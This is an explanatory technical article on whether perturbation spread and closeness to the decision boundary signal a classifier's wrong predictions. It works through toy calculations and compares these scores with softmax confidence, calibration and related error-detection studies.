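# Perturbation Spread and Closeness to the Decision Boundary as Signs of a Wrong Prediction

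## Decision boundaries, input changes and ways to score a prediction

A classifier is a program that assigns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, to one of a fixed list of classes. Most classifiers today are neural networks that output a probability for each class along with the label. A hospital or factory can use overall accuracy to see how often the labels are right on average, but not to decide which labels to act on and which to pass to a person. The usual guide for that decision is the probability of the predicted class. An alternative is perturbation spread, which is how far the probabilities move when the input is altered slightly and the classifier is run again.

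Suppose a network labels a photograph "cat" with probability 0.70, but labels it "dog" when the photograph is mirrored left to right or slightly blurred. The animal is the same in all three pictures, so at least one label is wrong, though the change of label alone does not show which. The question is whether the original "cat" label is more likely to be wrong than another label that also had probability 0.70 but stayed the same under both changes.

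Bahat and Shakhnarovich (2018), in *Confidence from Invariance to Image Transformations*, show a real pair much like this from STL-10, a collection of object photographs. The network gave its top class the same probability on both images, but it was right about one and wrong about the other. Bahat and Shakhnarovich mirrored each image, blurred it, turned it grey, raised its contrast and adjusted its brightness curve. The probabilities stayed fairly steady for the correct image and swung widely for the wrong one. A second pair behaved the same way, even though the network's top probability was close to 1 on both images. These pairs were chosen as illustrations, so they don't show how often the pattern holds.

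### The margin and the distance

The last layer of the network computes a raw score for each class, the logit. The softmax function turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_J$ into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$p_j = \frac{e^{z_j}}{\sum_i e^{z_i}}$$

Softmax confidence is the highest predicted probability, and the logit margin is the gap between the two highest logits. Logits of 4, 2 and 1 give probabilities of about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04, so the confidence is 0.84 and the margin is 2. The two scores usually rise and fall together, but confidence depends on all the logits, not only the top two. With ten classes, one logit at 4 and the other nine at 2, the margin is still 2 but the confidence drops to 0.45, because the other nine classes together receive 0.55 of the probability.

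The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the top two classes tie, so the margin there is zero. The boundary distance of an input $x$ is the size of the smallest change $\delta$ that alters the predicted class $\hat y$:

$$d(x) = \min \{\, \lVert \delta \rVert : \hat y(x+\delta) \neq \hat y(x) \,\}$$

The margin is measured in the network's output, while the distance is measured in its input, in units such as pixel brightness. The two are easy to confuse because people call both "closeness to the boundary", but neither determines the other.

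Two networks can have decision boundaries at the same distance from an input but differ in margin and confidence. Suppose the input is a single number $x$, network A gives its two classes the logits $5x$ and $-5x$, and network B gives them $x/4$ and $-x/4$. Both networks have their boundary at zero, so the input $x = 0.2$ is at distance 0.2 from each boundary. At this input, A has a margin of 2 and a confidence of 0.88, while B has a margin of 0.1 and a confidence of 0.52.

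The margin and the distance to the decision boundary are related through how fast the logits can change. Suppose the logits never move by more than $L$ times the size of the input change, where $L$ is called a Lipschitz constant. Kalita and Singh (2026) prove, in a slightly more general form, in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* that no change of size $\varepsilon$ can then flip the label if the margin exceeds $\sqrt{2}\,L\varepsilon$. The $\sqrt{2}$ comes from the worst case, in which the top logit falls by some amount $a$ and the runner-up rises by $a$, so the gap closes by $2a$ while the logits as a whole move a distance of $\sqrt{2}\,a$. The distance to the boundary is therefore at least $\text{margin}/(\sqrt{2}L)$. For network A, this lower bound is exactly 0.2.

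For a deep network, a tight value of $L$ is usually unknown, and finding the true distance to the boundary means searching an enormous number of directions. Perturbing the input takes less computation because it tests only a few directions. An image that passes every test may therefore still lie very close to a boundary in an untested direction.

### Four ways to measure spread

A perturbation has to leave the correct label unchanged, and whether it does depends on the task. A mirrored photo of a cat still shows a cat, but a mirrored "b" looks like a "d". In *Natural and Adversarial Error Detection using Invariance to Image Transformations*, Bahat, Irani and Shakhnarovich (2019) acknowledge that they have no principled definition of a "natural" transformation and rely on intuition to recognise one.

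Take the cat photograph again, with $K = 4$ altered copies $x^{(1)}, \dots, x^{(4)}$ and these invented outputs:

| Version | Cat | Dog | Fox | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | cat |
| Mirrored | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.10 | dog |
| Blurred | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.10 | dog |
| Greyscale | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | cat |
| Higher contrast | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 | cat |

**Flip rate** is the share of copies whose label differs from the original one:

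$$F(x) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathbf{1}\big[\hat y(x^{(k)}) \neq \hat y(x)\big]$$

Here the flip rate $F$ is 2/4 = 0.5. Kalita and Singh use the complement, label stability, which is $1 - F$. The same count works for text, and *Stability-Aware Prompt Optimization for Clinical Data Abstraction* (2026) computes a flip rate for a language model over $K$ rewordings of its instructions. The flip rate only measures changes of label, so in a two-class problem it stays the same when the predicted class's probability falls from 0.99 to 0.51.

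**Variance of the predicted class's probability** picks up such movements. Write $c$ for the class predicted on the original, and $\bar p_c$ for the mean of its probability over the copies:

$$V(x) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \big(p_c(x^{(k)}) - \bar p_c\big)^2$$

The cat probabilities of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 have mean 0.5 and variance 0.05. Keeping $c$ fixed matters because a measure based on the top probability can miss a label change. Kalita and Singh point this out about their own measure, confidence deviation, which averages the absolute change in the top probability, whichever class holds it. In the table, the mirrored copy has a top probability of 0.70, the same as the original, so it contributes a deviation of zero although the label has changed. Variance can also miss label changes, since it would be zero if every copy had a cat probability of 0.2, even though every label had flipped.

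**Kullback-Leibler divergence** compares the whole list of probabilities with the original list:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(x^{(k)})\big) = \sum_j p_j(x)\,\log\frac{p_j(x)}{p_j(x^{(k)})}$$

The divergence is zero when the two probability lists are identical and grows as they differ more. With natural logarithms, it is 0.63 for the mirrored copy, 0.03 for the greyscale copy, and 0.23 on average over the four copies. Bahat and colleagues used a single mirrored copy and rejected the prediction when the divergence exceeded a threshold. They report that other distances between probability lists, such as the squared distance, behave similarly.

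**Entropy of the averaged output** first averages the copies' probabilities into one list $\bar p$ and then measures how evenly that list is spread:

$$H(\bar p) = -\sum_j \bar p_j \log \bar p_j$$

The averaged list is 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. Its entropy is 0.94, compared with 0.80 for the original output and a maximum of 1.10 for three classes. *zoNNscan* (Jaouen and Le Merrer, 2018) instead draws random points from a small box around the input, computes the entropy of each output first, and then averages the entropies. Doing this for the table's four copies gives 0.82.

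Taking the entropy of the averaged output can give a different result from averaging the entropies of the separate outputs. Suppose a two-class model returns 0.5 for each class on both perturbed copies of an input. Both calculations give 0.69. If the model instead returns 0.99 for the first class on one copy and 0.99 for the second class on the other, the averaged output is still 0.5 for each class and its entropy is still 0.69, but the average of the separate entropies is only 0.06. Subtracting the second number from the first isolates the disagreement between the copies, which neither number does alone. The difference is zero when the outputs agree and 0.64 when they contradict each other as in this example.

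Test-time augmentation, the common practice of running a model on several altered copies of an input and averaging the outputs, is meant to improve the answer. In the cat example, it returns "cat" at 0.5, which doesn't show that the model labeled half the copies "dog". A spread score keeps the original answer and uses disagreement among the outputs as a warning that it may be wrong. A method can succeed at one of these jobs and fail at the other, so a gain in accuracy from averaging is not evidence that disagreement finds errors.

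### Changing the input or changing the model

Spread can also come from varying the classifier while keeping the input fixed. Dropout switches off random units of the network on each run. Ensembling trains several networks separately and compares their answers. The thesis *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) describes a variance score over snapshots of one network saved during training. This score was weaker than the thesis's main method for deciding when to abstain.

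Changing the input tests whether one fixed network keeps its answer for images close to this one, while changing the model tests whether other networks that fit the training data equally well would have given the same answer. The second test is closer to measuring what statisticians call epistemic uncertainty, the part that more training data would reduce. *A Data-Driven Measure of Relative Uncertainty for Misclassification Detection* (Dadalto, Romanelli and colleagues, 2023) contrasts this with aleatoric uncertainty, which lies in the data itself and remains however much one collects, as with a smudged digit that could be a 4 or a 9.

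If every network in an ensemble draws the boundary between 4 and 9 in the same place, small changes can flip the prediction for a smudged digit near that boundary even though the networks agree about it. For an image unlike anything in the training set, each network can keep the same answer under small changes while the networks disagree with one another. In practice, sensitivity to small changes and disagreement between networks often occur together. Kang, Feldt and Yoo (2020), in *SINVAD*, generated digit images designed to confuse a network, and versions of the network with different units dropped disagreed more about these images than about ordinary test images.

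The methods also differ in the access and computation they need. Altering the input requires only the ability to submit an image and read the probabilities, while dropout requires control of the network's weights. Bahat and colleagues count 30 or 50 runs per image for the dropout versions they compared against.

### Scoring an error detector

Researchers evaluate each of these scores on test inputs with known labels. They mark each prediction right or wrong, then measure how well ranking the predictions by score separates the two groups. This differs from calibration, which is whether predictions made with 80% confidence, for example, are right 80% of the time.

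Here are five invented predictions, ordered by softmax confidence. The last column gives the error rate if the system answers that row and every row above it, and abstains on the rest.

| Prediction | Confidence | Flip rate | Outcome | Error rate so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0 | right | 0% |
| B | 0.90 | 0.5 | wrong | 50% |
| C | 0.80 | 0 | right | 33% |
| D | 0.60 | 0.25 | right | 25% |
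| E | 0.55 | 0 | wrong | 40% |

The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) is the chance that a randomly chosen right prediction scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. Three right and two wrong predictions make six pairs. Ranking by confidence puts four pairs in the right order (A above B, and A, C and D above E) and two in the wrong order (B above C and D). Its AUROC is 4/6, or 0.67, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

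A low flip rate should mean a right prediction. A, C and D flip less often than B, which gives 3 points. A and C tie with E, and each tie counts half, which adds 1. D flips more often than E, which adds 0. The total is again 4 out of 6. The two scores have the same AUROC but miss different errors, since confidence misses B and the flip rate misses E, a stable error. Comparing AUROC values therefore does not show whether one score finds errors that the other misses.

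The last column of the table traces a risk-coverage curve. Coverage is the share of inputs the system answers, and risk is the error rate on those inputs. A useful score keeps risk low until coverage is nearly complete. Bahat and Shakhnarovich plot accuracy (one minus risk) instead, which flips the curve vertically.

A third measure is the false-alarm rate, the share of correct predictions rejected when the threshold is set to catch 95% of errors. In the toy set, catching both errors by confidence requires rejecting every prediction at 0.90 or below, including two of the three correct ones, while catching them by flip rate requires rejecting all five predictions.

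On real data this measure is often sobering. Granese, Romanelli and colleagues (2021), in *DOCTOR*, report these figures for plain softmax confidence on three standard image collections:

| Image collection | Classifier accuracy | AUROC | False alarms at 95% of errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 95% | 0.938 | 18.2% |
| SVHN | 96% | 0.923 | 38.6% |
| TinyImageNet | 63% | 0.849 | 45.8% |

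CIFAR-10 and SVHN have nearly the same AUROC, but the false-alarm rate is twice as high on SVHN, presumably because a few confident errors there force the threshold up. Out of 100 predictions on TinyImageNet, the system would keep about 34 right answers and 2 wrong ones and reject the other 64. Some papers instead fix the share of right predictions that the system accepts. Dadalto and colleagues set it at 95% and report the share of errors that are also accepted, so their percentages are not comparable with those of Granese and colleagues, though both metrics have "95%" in the name.

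### The reject option

Abstaining on doubtful inputs predates modern neural networks. In a 1957 paper on character recognition, C. K. Chow derived a rule for when a machine should reject a character instead of reading it. The machine rejects the character when the probability of its most likely class falls below a fixed threshold. Chow proved that no other rule with the same rejection rate makes fewer errors, and in 1970 he worked out the general trade-off between errors and rejections.

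If a wrong answer has a loss of 1 and a rejection has a loss of $c$, then answering with a class of probability $p$ has an average loss of $1 - p$, so rejecting is better whenever $1 - p > c$. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the two-class example of $c = 0.2$, where the system answers only when the probability is above 0.8. Probabilities of 0.88 and 0.96 therefore lead to the same decision.

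Chow's proof assumes that the exact class probabilities are known, but *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) points out that nobody has them in practice. If softmax confidence were the exact probability of being right on each input, the chance of error would already be known, and perturbed copies could add nothing. Perturbation spread can therefore help only on inputs where the softmax confidence is inaccurate.

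## A calculated case: two overlapping classes and one boundary

Although the exact class probabilities are unknown for a real network, a formula gives them for every input in an invented problem with known class distributions. The argument for perturbation spread can then be checked by calculation. It has three steps:

1. Near a decision boundary the classes overlap, so errors are common there.
2. Small perturbations push an input near the boundary across it, so its label flips and its probabilities move.
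3. A prediction with a high flip rate or a wide spread is therefore more likely than others to be wrong.

### Where the errors are

Suppose every input is a single number $x$ and comes from one of two equally common classes. Values from the lower class follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with mean −1 and variance 1. Values from the upper class follow one with mean +1 and variance 1. At any $x$, the upper curve is $e^{2x}$ times as high as the lower one, so Bayes' theorem gives

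$$P(\text{upper} \mid x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-2x}}$$

Duarte, Seljak and Terao (2025) explain in *Machine Learning*, a review chapter for particle physicists, that a two-class network trained with the standard loss function learns to approximate this probability. A network that had learned it exactly could give the upper class the logit $x$ and the lower class $-x$, which would put the decision boundary at $x = 0$.

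Even this ideal network mislabels 15.9% of inputs, because each bell curve has a tail on the wrong side of zero. Statisticians call this unavoidable minimum the Bayes error, and *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* (2024) illustrates it with a similar picture of two curves with their overlap shaded. About 48% of inputs lie within 1 unit of the boundary, and they account for 86% of the errors. The error rate is 28% within that distance and 4% beyond it. The first step therefore holds here, though the network is still right 62% of the time within half a unit of the boundary.

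There is some evidence of the same pattern in real networks. Jaouen and Le Merrer found 182 handwritten digits on which three networks did not all agree, so at least one network was wrong about each. On a scale from 0 to 1, their entropy score for one network averaged 0.69 around the disputed digits and 0.37 around ordinary test digits, but for another the averages were much closer, at 0.30 and 0.24. They did not check which networks were wrong, so the result does not show that the score can identify a particular network's errors.

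### Flip rate and spread at three points

We perturb each input by adding normal noise with standard deviation $s = 0.5$. A perturbed copy's predicted class flips when the noise carries the copy past the boundary at zero. As the number of copies grows, the flip rate approaches the area of the noise curve beyond the boundary, $\Phi(-|x|/s)$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function.

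A common shortcut estimates the spread of the probability by multiplying the size of the noise by the slope of the probability curve. If $p$ is the probability of the upper class, the slope is $2p(1-p)$, so the standard deviation is roughly $2p(1-p)s$. The table compares this estimate with the exact standard deviation, computed by numerical integration.

| $x$ | Chance of error | Flip rate | Spread by the shortcut | Exact spread |
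|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.450 | 0.421 | 0.248 | 0.207 |
| 1 | 0.119 | 0.023 | 0.105 | 0.125 |
| 2 | 0.018 | 0.00003 | 0.018 | 0.032 |

The shortcut approximates the probability curve with a straight line. *Calibrated Sampling-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Bayesian Deep Learning* (2026) states that this kind of approximation is inaccurate where the curve bends strongly or the input noise is large. At $x = 2$ the exact spread is nearly twice the shortcut's estimate.

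Every column falls as $x$ moves away from the boundary, so the second and third steps hold too. But softmax confidence, which here equals one minus the chance of error, ranks the points in the same order. Confidence, flip rate and spread all have an AUROC of 0.80. Because the confidence is exact, no other score computed from $x$ can have a higher AUROC. Kalita and Singh prove more generally that perturbed copies add nothing if, given the logits, how the copies move is independent of whether the prediction is right.

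The flip rate and the spread are also not error probabilities. At $x = 1$ the flip rate is about a fifth of the chance of error, and at $x = 2$ it is more than 500 times too small. The shortcut spread matches the chance of error at $x = 2$ only because of the choice of noise, and halving $s$ would halve the spread to 0.009. Making the flip rate equal to the chance of error takes $s = 0.80$ at the first point, 0.85 at the second and 0.95 at the third. No single value works everywhere, and finding a good compromise requires the error rates that the flip rate was meant to estimate.

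In practice, the flip rate also comes from a limited number of copies. At $x = 1$ only about one copy in 44 flips, so a set of 20 copies contains no flips 63% of the time. The measured flip rate is then zero, the same as at $x = 2$, although an error is more than six times as likely at $x = 1$. The spread still differs between the two points.

### Inflated confidence

If the network multiplies all its logits by three, the boundary stays at zero, so no label or flip rate changes. The confidence at $x = 1$ rises from 0.881 to 0.998, but the chance of error is still 11.9%.

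The inflated confidence badly misleads a user who relies on it. If a system answers only when the confidence is at least 0.95, the original network answers inputs at least 1.47 units from the boundary, where the chance of error is at most 5%. The inflated network answers inputs as close as 0.49 units, where the chance of error is 27%. The flip rate at $x = 1$ is 0.023 for both networks, so the inflation does not affect it, and it cannot be used to detect the inflation. The flip rate also ranks the inputs no better than the confidence does, because tripling the logits leaves the order of the confidences unchanged. Dividing the logits by three fully corrects the confidence and requires no perturbed copies.

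The spread of the probability does not help much in detecting the inflation. At $x = 1$ its exact value is about 0.125 for both networks, although the shortcut gives 0.105 for the original network and 0.007 for the inflated one. At $x = 0.1$ the shortcut gives 0.69 for the inflated network, which is impossible because a number between 0 and 1 cannot have a standard deviation above 0.5. The exact value there is 0.36.

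### Stable errors

The argument breaks down more seriously when the network has put its boundary in the wrong place. The classes overlap most around zero, but suppose the network has learned a boundary at 1.5, with logits that differ by $2(x - 1.5)$. It assigns the input $x = 0.5$ to the lower class. That input lies one unit from the boundary, so only 2.3% of its perturbed copies flip. But the true probability of the upper class there is 0.731, so the prediction is wrong 73% of the time. Most errors at this point are stable errors, wrong predictions that keep their label under perturbation.

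The flip rate also raises false alarms. At $x = 1.6$ the network answers "upper" and 42% of the copies flip, but the answer is right 96% of the time. By flip rate, this prediction looks far worse than the one at $x = 0.5$, which is probably wrong. Softmax confidence fails in the same way: it is 0.881 at $x = 0.5$ and 0.55 at $x = 1.6$. Both scores depend on the distance to the learned boundary and contain no information about where the boundary should be.

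The damage is easy to miss in an overall score. Moving the boundary from 0 to 1.5 raises the error rate from 16% to 35%, but the AUROC of the flip rate falls only from 0.80 to 0.76, because many inputs far to the left are still both stable and correctly classified. However, the share of errors with a flip rate of 2.3% or less rises from 14% to 44%.

A network can learn such a boundary without any fault in its training. If the lower class is 20 times as common in the training data, the best boundary for those data is where $e^{2x} = 20$, at about $x = 1.5$. The network's probabilities are right for that mixture but wrong for a population in which the classes are equally common. Duarte and colleagues point out that probabilities lose their calibration when the class shares change, and that Bayes' theorem can correct them if both sets of shares are known. Here the correction adds $\ln 20$, about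 3, to the upper class's logit and moves the boundary back to $x = 0$. Perturbing a single input cannot reveal the class shares needed for this correction.

Kalita and Singh produced this failure deliberately in an image classifier. They removed 98% of the bird and cat images from the CIFAR-10 training set, then tested on equal numbers of every class. The recognition rate for birds and cats fell from 77% to 9%. Label stability on those images fell only from 0.87 to 0.82, so most copies of a misclassified image repeated the mistake.

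Stable errors also occur without an artificial shortage of examples, and some evidence suggests that many models share them. *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations* (2026) measures how often a model repeats a wrong answer after an image is altered, using 500 images. Under one set of alterations, wrong answers persisted 61% of the time when at least three quarters of the models from other families made the same mistake on the clean image, and 27% of the time when a quarter or fewer did. Under a more varied set, the figures were 19% and 6%. The comparison doesn't adjust for the model's confidence on the clean image, and some widely shared "mistakes" may be errors in the dataset's labels. Still, the result fits the calculation, since models that learn from similar data could well misplace the same boundary, and their agreement would then not guard against the error.

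### When the flip rate does estimate an error

The flip rate estimates a real error probability in a different kind of problem, where the true value of a quantity determines the class exactly but the classifier sees only a noisy reading of it. In the two-class example, by contrast, an input at $x = 1$ can belong to either class, and measuring $x$ more precisely would not settle which.

Engineers face this problem when they check a product against a limit. *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012), a guide from the International Organization of Legal Metrology (OIML), gives the example of a Zener diode, an electronic component whose breakdown voltage must be no higher than −5.40 volts. The reading is −5.47 volts with a standard uncertainty of 0.05, so the limit is 1.4 standard deviations away. The diode has a 92% chance of meeting the specification, so the label "pass" has an 8% chance of being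 wrong. If we repeatedly add normal noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 volts to the reading, the result also crosses the limit 8% of the time. The two figures match because the normal distribution is symmetric, so a true value 0.07 volts above the reading is as likely as a perturbed copy 0.07 volts above it.

This works only if the noise in the copies has the same size and shape as the real measurement error, and if the engineer knows almost nothing about the diode before measuring it. With useful earlier information, the guide's method shifts the best estimate towards the earlier average and reduces the uncertainty. For example, if diodes from this factory average −5.50 volts with a standard deviation of 0.05, the best estimate becomes −5.485 volts with an uncertainty of 0.035, and the chance of a wrong "pass" drops to 0.8%, a tenth of the flip rate.

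Another advantage of the diode example is that a written specification fixes the boundary. A neural network has to learn its boundary from examples, and if it learns the wrong one, copies with realistic noise will still only show how often the network's prediction would change. Blurring or mirroring a photograph is even less like the diode case, because neither estimates the camera's possible error.

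Scher and Trügler (2022), in *Testing robustness of predictions of trained classifiers against naturally occurring perturbations*, define robustness as the probability that a prediction stays the same under the noise and measurement error likely for that particular input, whether or not the prediction is right. They see a use for it in insurance, where a company that has turned down a customer may need to show that slightly different details would not have changed the decision.

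Scher and Trügler also tested the idea with measured uncertainty, on a network that predicts whether visibility at the airport in Graz, Austria, will be above or below 10 kilometres. The network uses ten weather variables from a dataset that supplies ten alternative versions of the weather for each hour. They used the differences among the versions to build the noise for each prediction, including correlations between errors in different variables. Many predictions almost never flipped, and none flipped more than half the time. These figures show how uncertain weather data affect the network's answer. To estimate the chance that the answer is wrong, one would also need to know how often the network is wrong when the weather data are exact.

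### Why the shortest distance is not enough

In the one-dimensional example, the flip rate depends only on the distance to the boundary and the size of the noise. With two or more input features, this holds only if the boundary is straight and the noise is the same in every direction.

Scher and Trügler work out the case of a boundary with a corner, as in a rule that accepts an item only if two measurements both exceed their limits. With noise of 0.5 on each measurement, an item that clears one limit by 0.5 and the other by a wide margin flips 16% of the time. An item that clears both limits by 0.5 is just as close to the boundary, but it flips 29% of the time because noise can push it out in two directions. The effect grows with the number of features. An item that clears a single limit by 1 flips 2.3% of the time, while one that clears 100 separate limits by exactly 1 each flips 90% of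 the time, even though both are the same distance from the boundary.

The flip rate depends on the direction of the noise even when the boundary is straight. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 perpendicular to the boundary and 0.25 parallel to it, the prediction for an input at distance 1 flips 2.3% of the time. Rotating the same noise by 90 degrees reduces the flip rate to 0.003%.

To see whether this affects trained models, Scher and Trügler compared the two measures on a small forest of decision trees for classifying iris flowers and on a neural network with 32 input features. They drew 10,000 noisy copies of each test point. The shortest distance to the boundary and the flip probability ranked the points in partly different orders for both models at every noise level tested. Changing the shape of the noise altered the results noticeably for the irises but hardly at all for the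 neural network. The two measures can therefore identify different predictions as fragile, though this comparison did not use the correct answers.

Counting flips is also limited, because the number of copies needed to explore an input's surroundings grows very quickly with the number of features. Scher and Trügler recommend their sampling method only for inputs with few features and offer no general solution for inputs as large as photographs.

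## Overconfident networks: calibration compared with finding errors

For inputs as large as photographs, the easiest estimate of the chance of error is still softmax confidence, which the network computes anyway. In modern networks, this confidence is often too high. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) compared a 5-layer network of an older design with a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. The 5-layer network's average confidence was close to its accuracy. The 110-layer network was more accurate, but its average confidence was far above its accuracy.

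Guo and colleagues link the problem to how large networks train, though they do not claim to have shown the cause. Once a network labels nearly every training image correctly, it can still lower its training loss by raising its confidence. In one run on CIFAR-100, the test error fell from 29% to 27% while the probabilities on test images got worse.

### Measuring calibration

Calibration, the match between confidence and the share of right answers, is perfect when the confidence $\hat p$ satisfies

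$$P(\hat y = y \mid \hat p = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p$$

A test set rarely contains many predictions with exactly the same confidence. Researchers therefore sort the predictions into bins of similar confidence and compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of right answers. The expected calibration error (ECE) averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{n_m}{n}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}_m - \mathrm{conf}_m\big|$$

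Here bin $m$ holds $n_m$ of the $n$ predictions. An invented set of 100 predictions gives an ECE of 0.07, or 7%:

| Confidence bin | Predictions | Average confidence | Share right | Gap | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 20 | 0.60 | 60% | 0 | 0 |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | 30 | 0.80 | 70% | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| 0.9 to 1.0 | 50 | 0.98 | 90% | 0.08 | 0.04 |

Binning can hide whether the errors in a bin have lower confidence than the right answers. Suppose the top bin has 25 predictions at 0.96, all of them right, and 25 at 1.00, of which 20 are right. The ECE would be the same if the five errors were among the predictions at 0.96 instead, but a threshold between the two values would then separate the errors from 25 of the 45 right answers.

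### One temperature for every prediction

Guo and colleagues found that a very simple correction works well. Temperature scaling divides every logit by the same number $T$, the temperature, before the softmax:

$$\hat q = \max_j \frac{e^{z_j/T}}{\sum_i e^{z_i/T}}$$

An engineer chooses $T$ after training, using labelled images that the network has not trained on. A temperature above 1 lowers the confidence. The predicted class stays the same, because dividing all the logits by the same positive number keeps the largest one largest. On the 110-layer network, temperature scaling cut the ECE from 16.5% to 1.3%. It lowered the ECE in 18 of the 19 combinations of network and dataset that Guo and colleagues tried, and in the other the network was already well calibrated.

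With two classes, the confidence depends only on the logit margin $m$ and equals $1/(1+e^{-m/T})$. A larger margin gives a higher confidence at every temperature, so changing the temperature does not change the order of the predictions or the AUROC. This is why dividing the tripled logits by three in the two-class example corrected the confidence without finding any more errors.

With more than two classes, the confidence is $1/(1+\sum_j e^{-g_j/T})$, where $g_j$ is the gap between the logits of the top class and rival class $j$. Changing the temperature $T$ can then change which of two images has the higher confidence. For example, in a ten-class network, image A might have one rival 2 logits behind the top class and the other eight very far behind, while image B has all nine rivals 5 logits behind. At $T=1$ the confidence is higher on B (0.94, compared with 0.88 on A), but at $T=2$ it is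 higher on A (0.73, compared with 0.58 on B).

On real networks, such reversals make little difference to error detection. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction*, fitted temperatures for several image classifiers, and the ranking of errors got slightly worse. Even when they used the test images to choose the best temperature, the improvement was negligible.

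### Two models and ten predictions

Calibration and ranking can come apart completely. Suppose two models each make ten predictions, seven right and three wrong, with these confidences:

| | Seven right predictions | Three wrong predictions | ECE (ten equal bins) | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated model | 0.70 each | 0.70 each | 0 | 0.5 |
| Overconfident model | 0.99 each | 0.95 each | 0.28 | 1 |

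The calibrated model's average confidence exactly matches its accuracy, but its confidence is useless for choosing which predictions to check. The overconfident model has an average confidence of 0.978 and is right only 70% of the time, but a confidence threshold of 0.97 keeps all its right answers and rejects all its wrong ones.

A perfectly calibrated model can't rank its predictions perfectly unless all of them are right. For example, 30% of its predictions with confidence 0.7 must be wrong, and those errors tie with the right answers at the same confidence. A calibrated model can still rank much better than the one in the table. A model that gives confidence 1 to five right predictions and 0.4 to five others, two of them right, also has an ECE of 0, but its AUROC is 0.86.

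### What the scores mean for one prediction

Suppose a classifier labels a photograph of a mole "benign" with confidence 0.9, but gives one of four altered copies a different label. If the classifier is calibrated, about 90% of its predictions at that confidence are right. That rate applies to a group of predictions, but a doctor can use it directly to weigh a missed cancer against an unnecessary referral.

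A good ranking instead means that a prediction with a higher score is more likely to be right than one with a lower score. A doctor can use the ranking to decide which cases to review first, but it gives no error rate until someone checks the predictions against known diagnoses.

The flip rate of 0.25 describes how the classifier behaves on this image, and computing it requires no known diagnoses. But as in the two-class example, it is not the probability that the prediction is wrong.

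Perturbation spread can be useful even if the confidence is perfectly calibrated, because calibration concerns averages. Suppose a network makes 100 predictions at confidence 0.9 and 90 are right. Of the 100, 20 flip under small changes to the input and 12 of those are right, while 78 of the 80 stable ones are right. The confidence matches the accuracy of the whole group, but it is far too high for the fragile predictions and slightly too low for the stable ones. Reviewing the 20 fragile predictions would catch eight of the ten errors.

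### Better calibration and worse ranking

Zhu and colleagues tested whether methods that improve calibration also help find errors. They trained four network designs on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, three times for each setting, and a smaller network on ImageNet, which has more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. Some of the methods change how the network is trained. Mixup trains on blends of two images with blended labels. Label smoothing sets the target probability for the correct class slightly below 1. Focal loss gives less weight to examples that the network already gets right with high confidence.

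For a 110-layer network on CIFAR-10, the results were:

| Training method | ECE | AUROC for errors | Errors accepted when 95% of right answers are accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 4.1% | 0.908 | 45% |
| Mixup | 3.0% | 0.869 | 41% |
| Focal loss | 1.6% | 0.907 | 46% |
| Flat minima | 0.5% | 0.938 | 40% |

Label smoothing had the largest effect on the ranking, lowering the AUROC to 0.819. It left the last measure at 45%, so the drop in AUROC must come from errors that were already above that threshold and now outrank more of the right answers. Zhu and colleagues explain that these methods lower confidence in general, including on easy, correct predictions, which then overlap more with the errors.

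The harm varied. Mixup slightly improved the last column for all four designs on CIFAR-10 and gave a better risk-coverage curve for three of the four on CIFAR-100. Comparison is difficult partly because retraining a network changes which predictions are wrong, so the AUROC values in the table come from different sets of errors.

The flat-minima row shows that calibration and ranking can improve together. For this method, Zhu and colleagues looked for weights that could change a little without raising the loss much, and averaged the weights from several points in training. A later paper, *Revisiting Confidence Estimation* (2024), reports that many methods for detecting inputs unlike the training data also made errors harder to find.

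Qiu and Miikkulainen (2022), in *Detecting Misclassification Errors in Neural Networks with a Gaussian Process Model*, argue that calibration generally keeps predictions in the same order of confidence and so cannot better separate right predictions from wrong ones. They do not test this claim, and it fits temperature scaling better than the training methods above, which do change the order. Their own error-detection method, RED, gives each labelled example a target of 1 if the network was right and 0 if it was wrong, then trains a second model to predict the difference between this target and the softmax confidence. The second model takes the example and the network's full list of probabilities as inputs. For a new input, RED adds the predicted difference to the confidence.

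Qiu and Miikkulainen compared RED with softmax confidence on 125 public datasets, training ten networks on each. They measured average precision, which is higher when a score ranks errors as the most suspect predictions. On this measure, RED was significantly better on 87 datasets and significantly worse on none. By AUROC, it was better on 61 and worse on one. The gains on photographs were modest. For one CIFAR-10 network, average precision rose from 47.1% to 49.9%.

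These results show that a network's confidence often leaves out information that can help find errors. But RED learns to use this information from labelled mistakes, while perturbation spread uses no labels. If a network repeatedly makes the same stable error, RED could in principle learn to flag it, but the flip rate would stay low.

### How hard softmax confidence is to beat

Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection in Image Classification*, compared 13 scores on six image collections, including wildlife photographs and microscope images of tissue. They tested ordinary images, corrupted images, unfamiliar varieties of known classes and entirely new classes. None of the more elaborate methods beat softmax confidence across this range, whether that confidence was taken from a single run or averaged over 50 runs with dropout. The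 main exception was entirely new classes, where scores computed from the raw logits or the network's internal features often did better.

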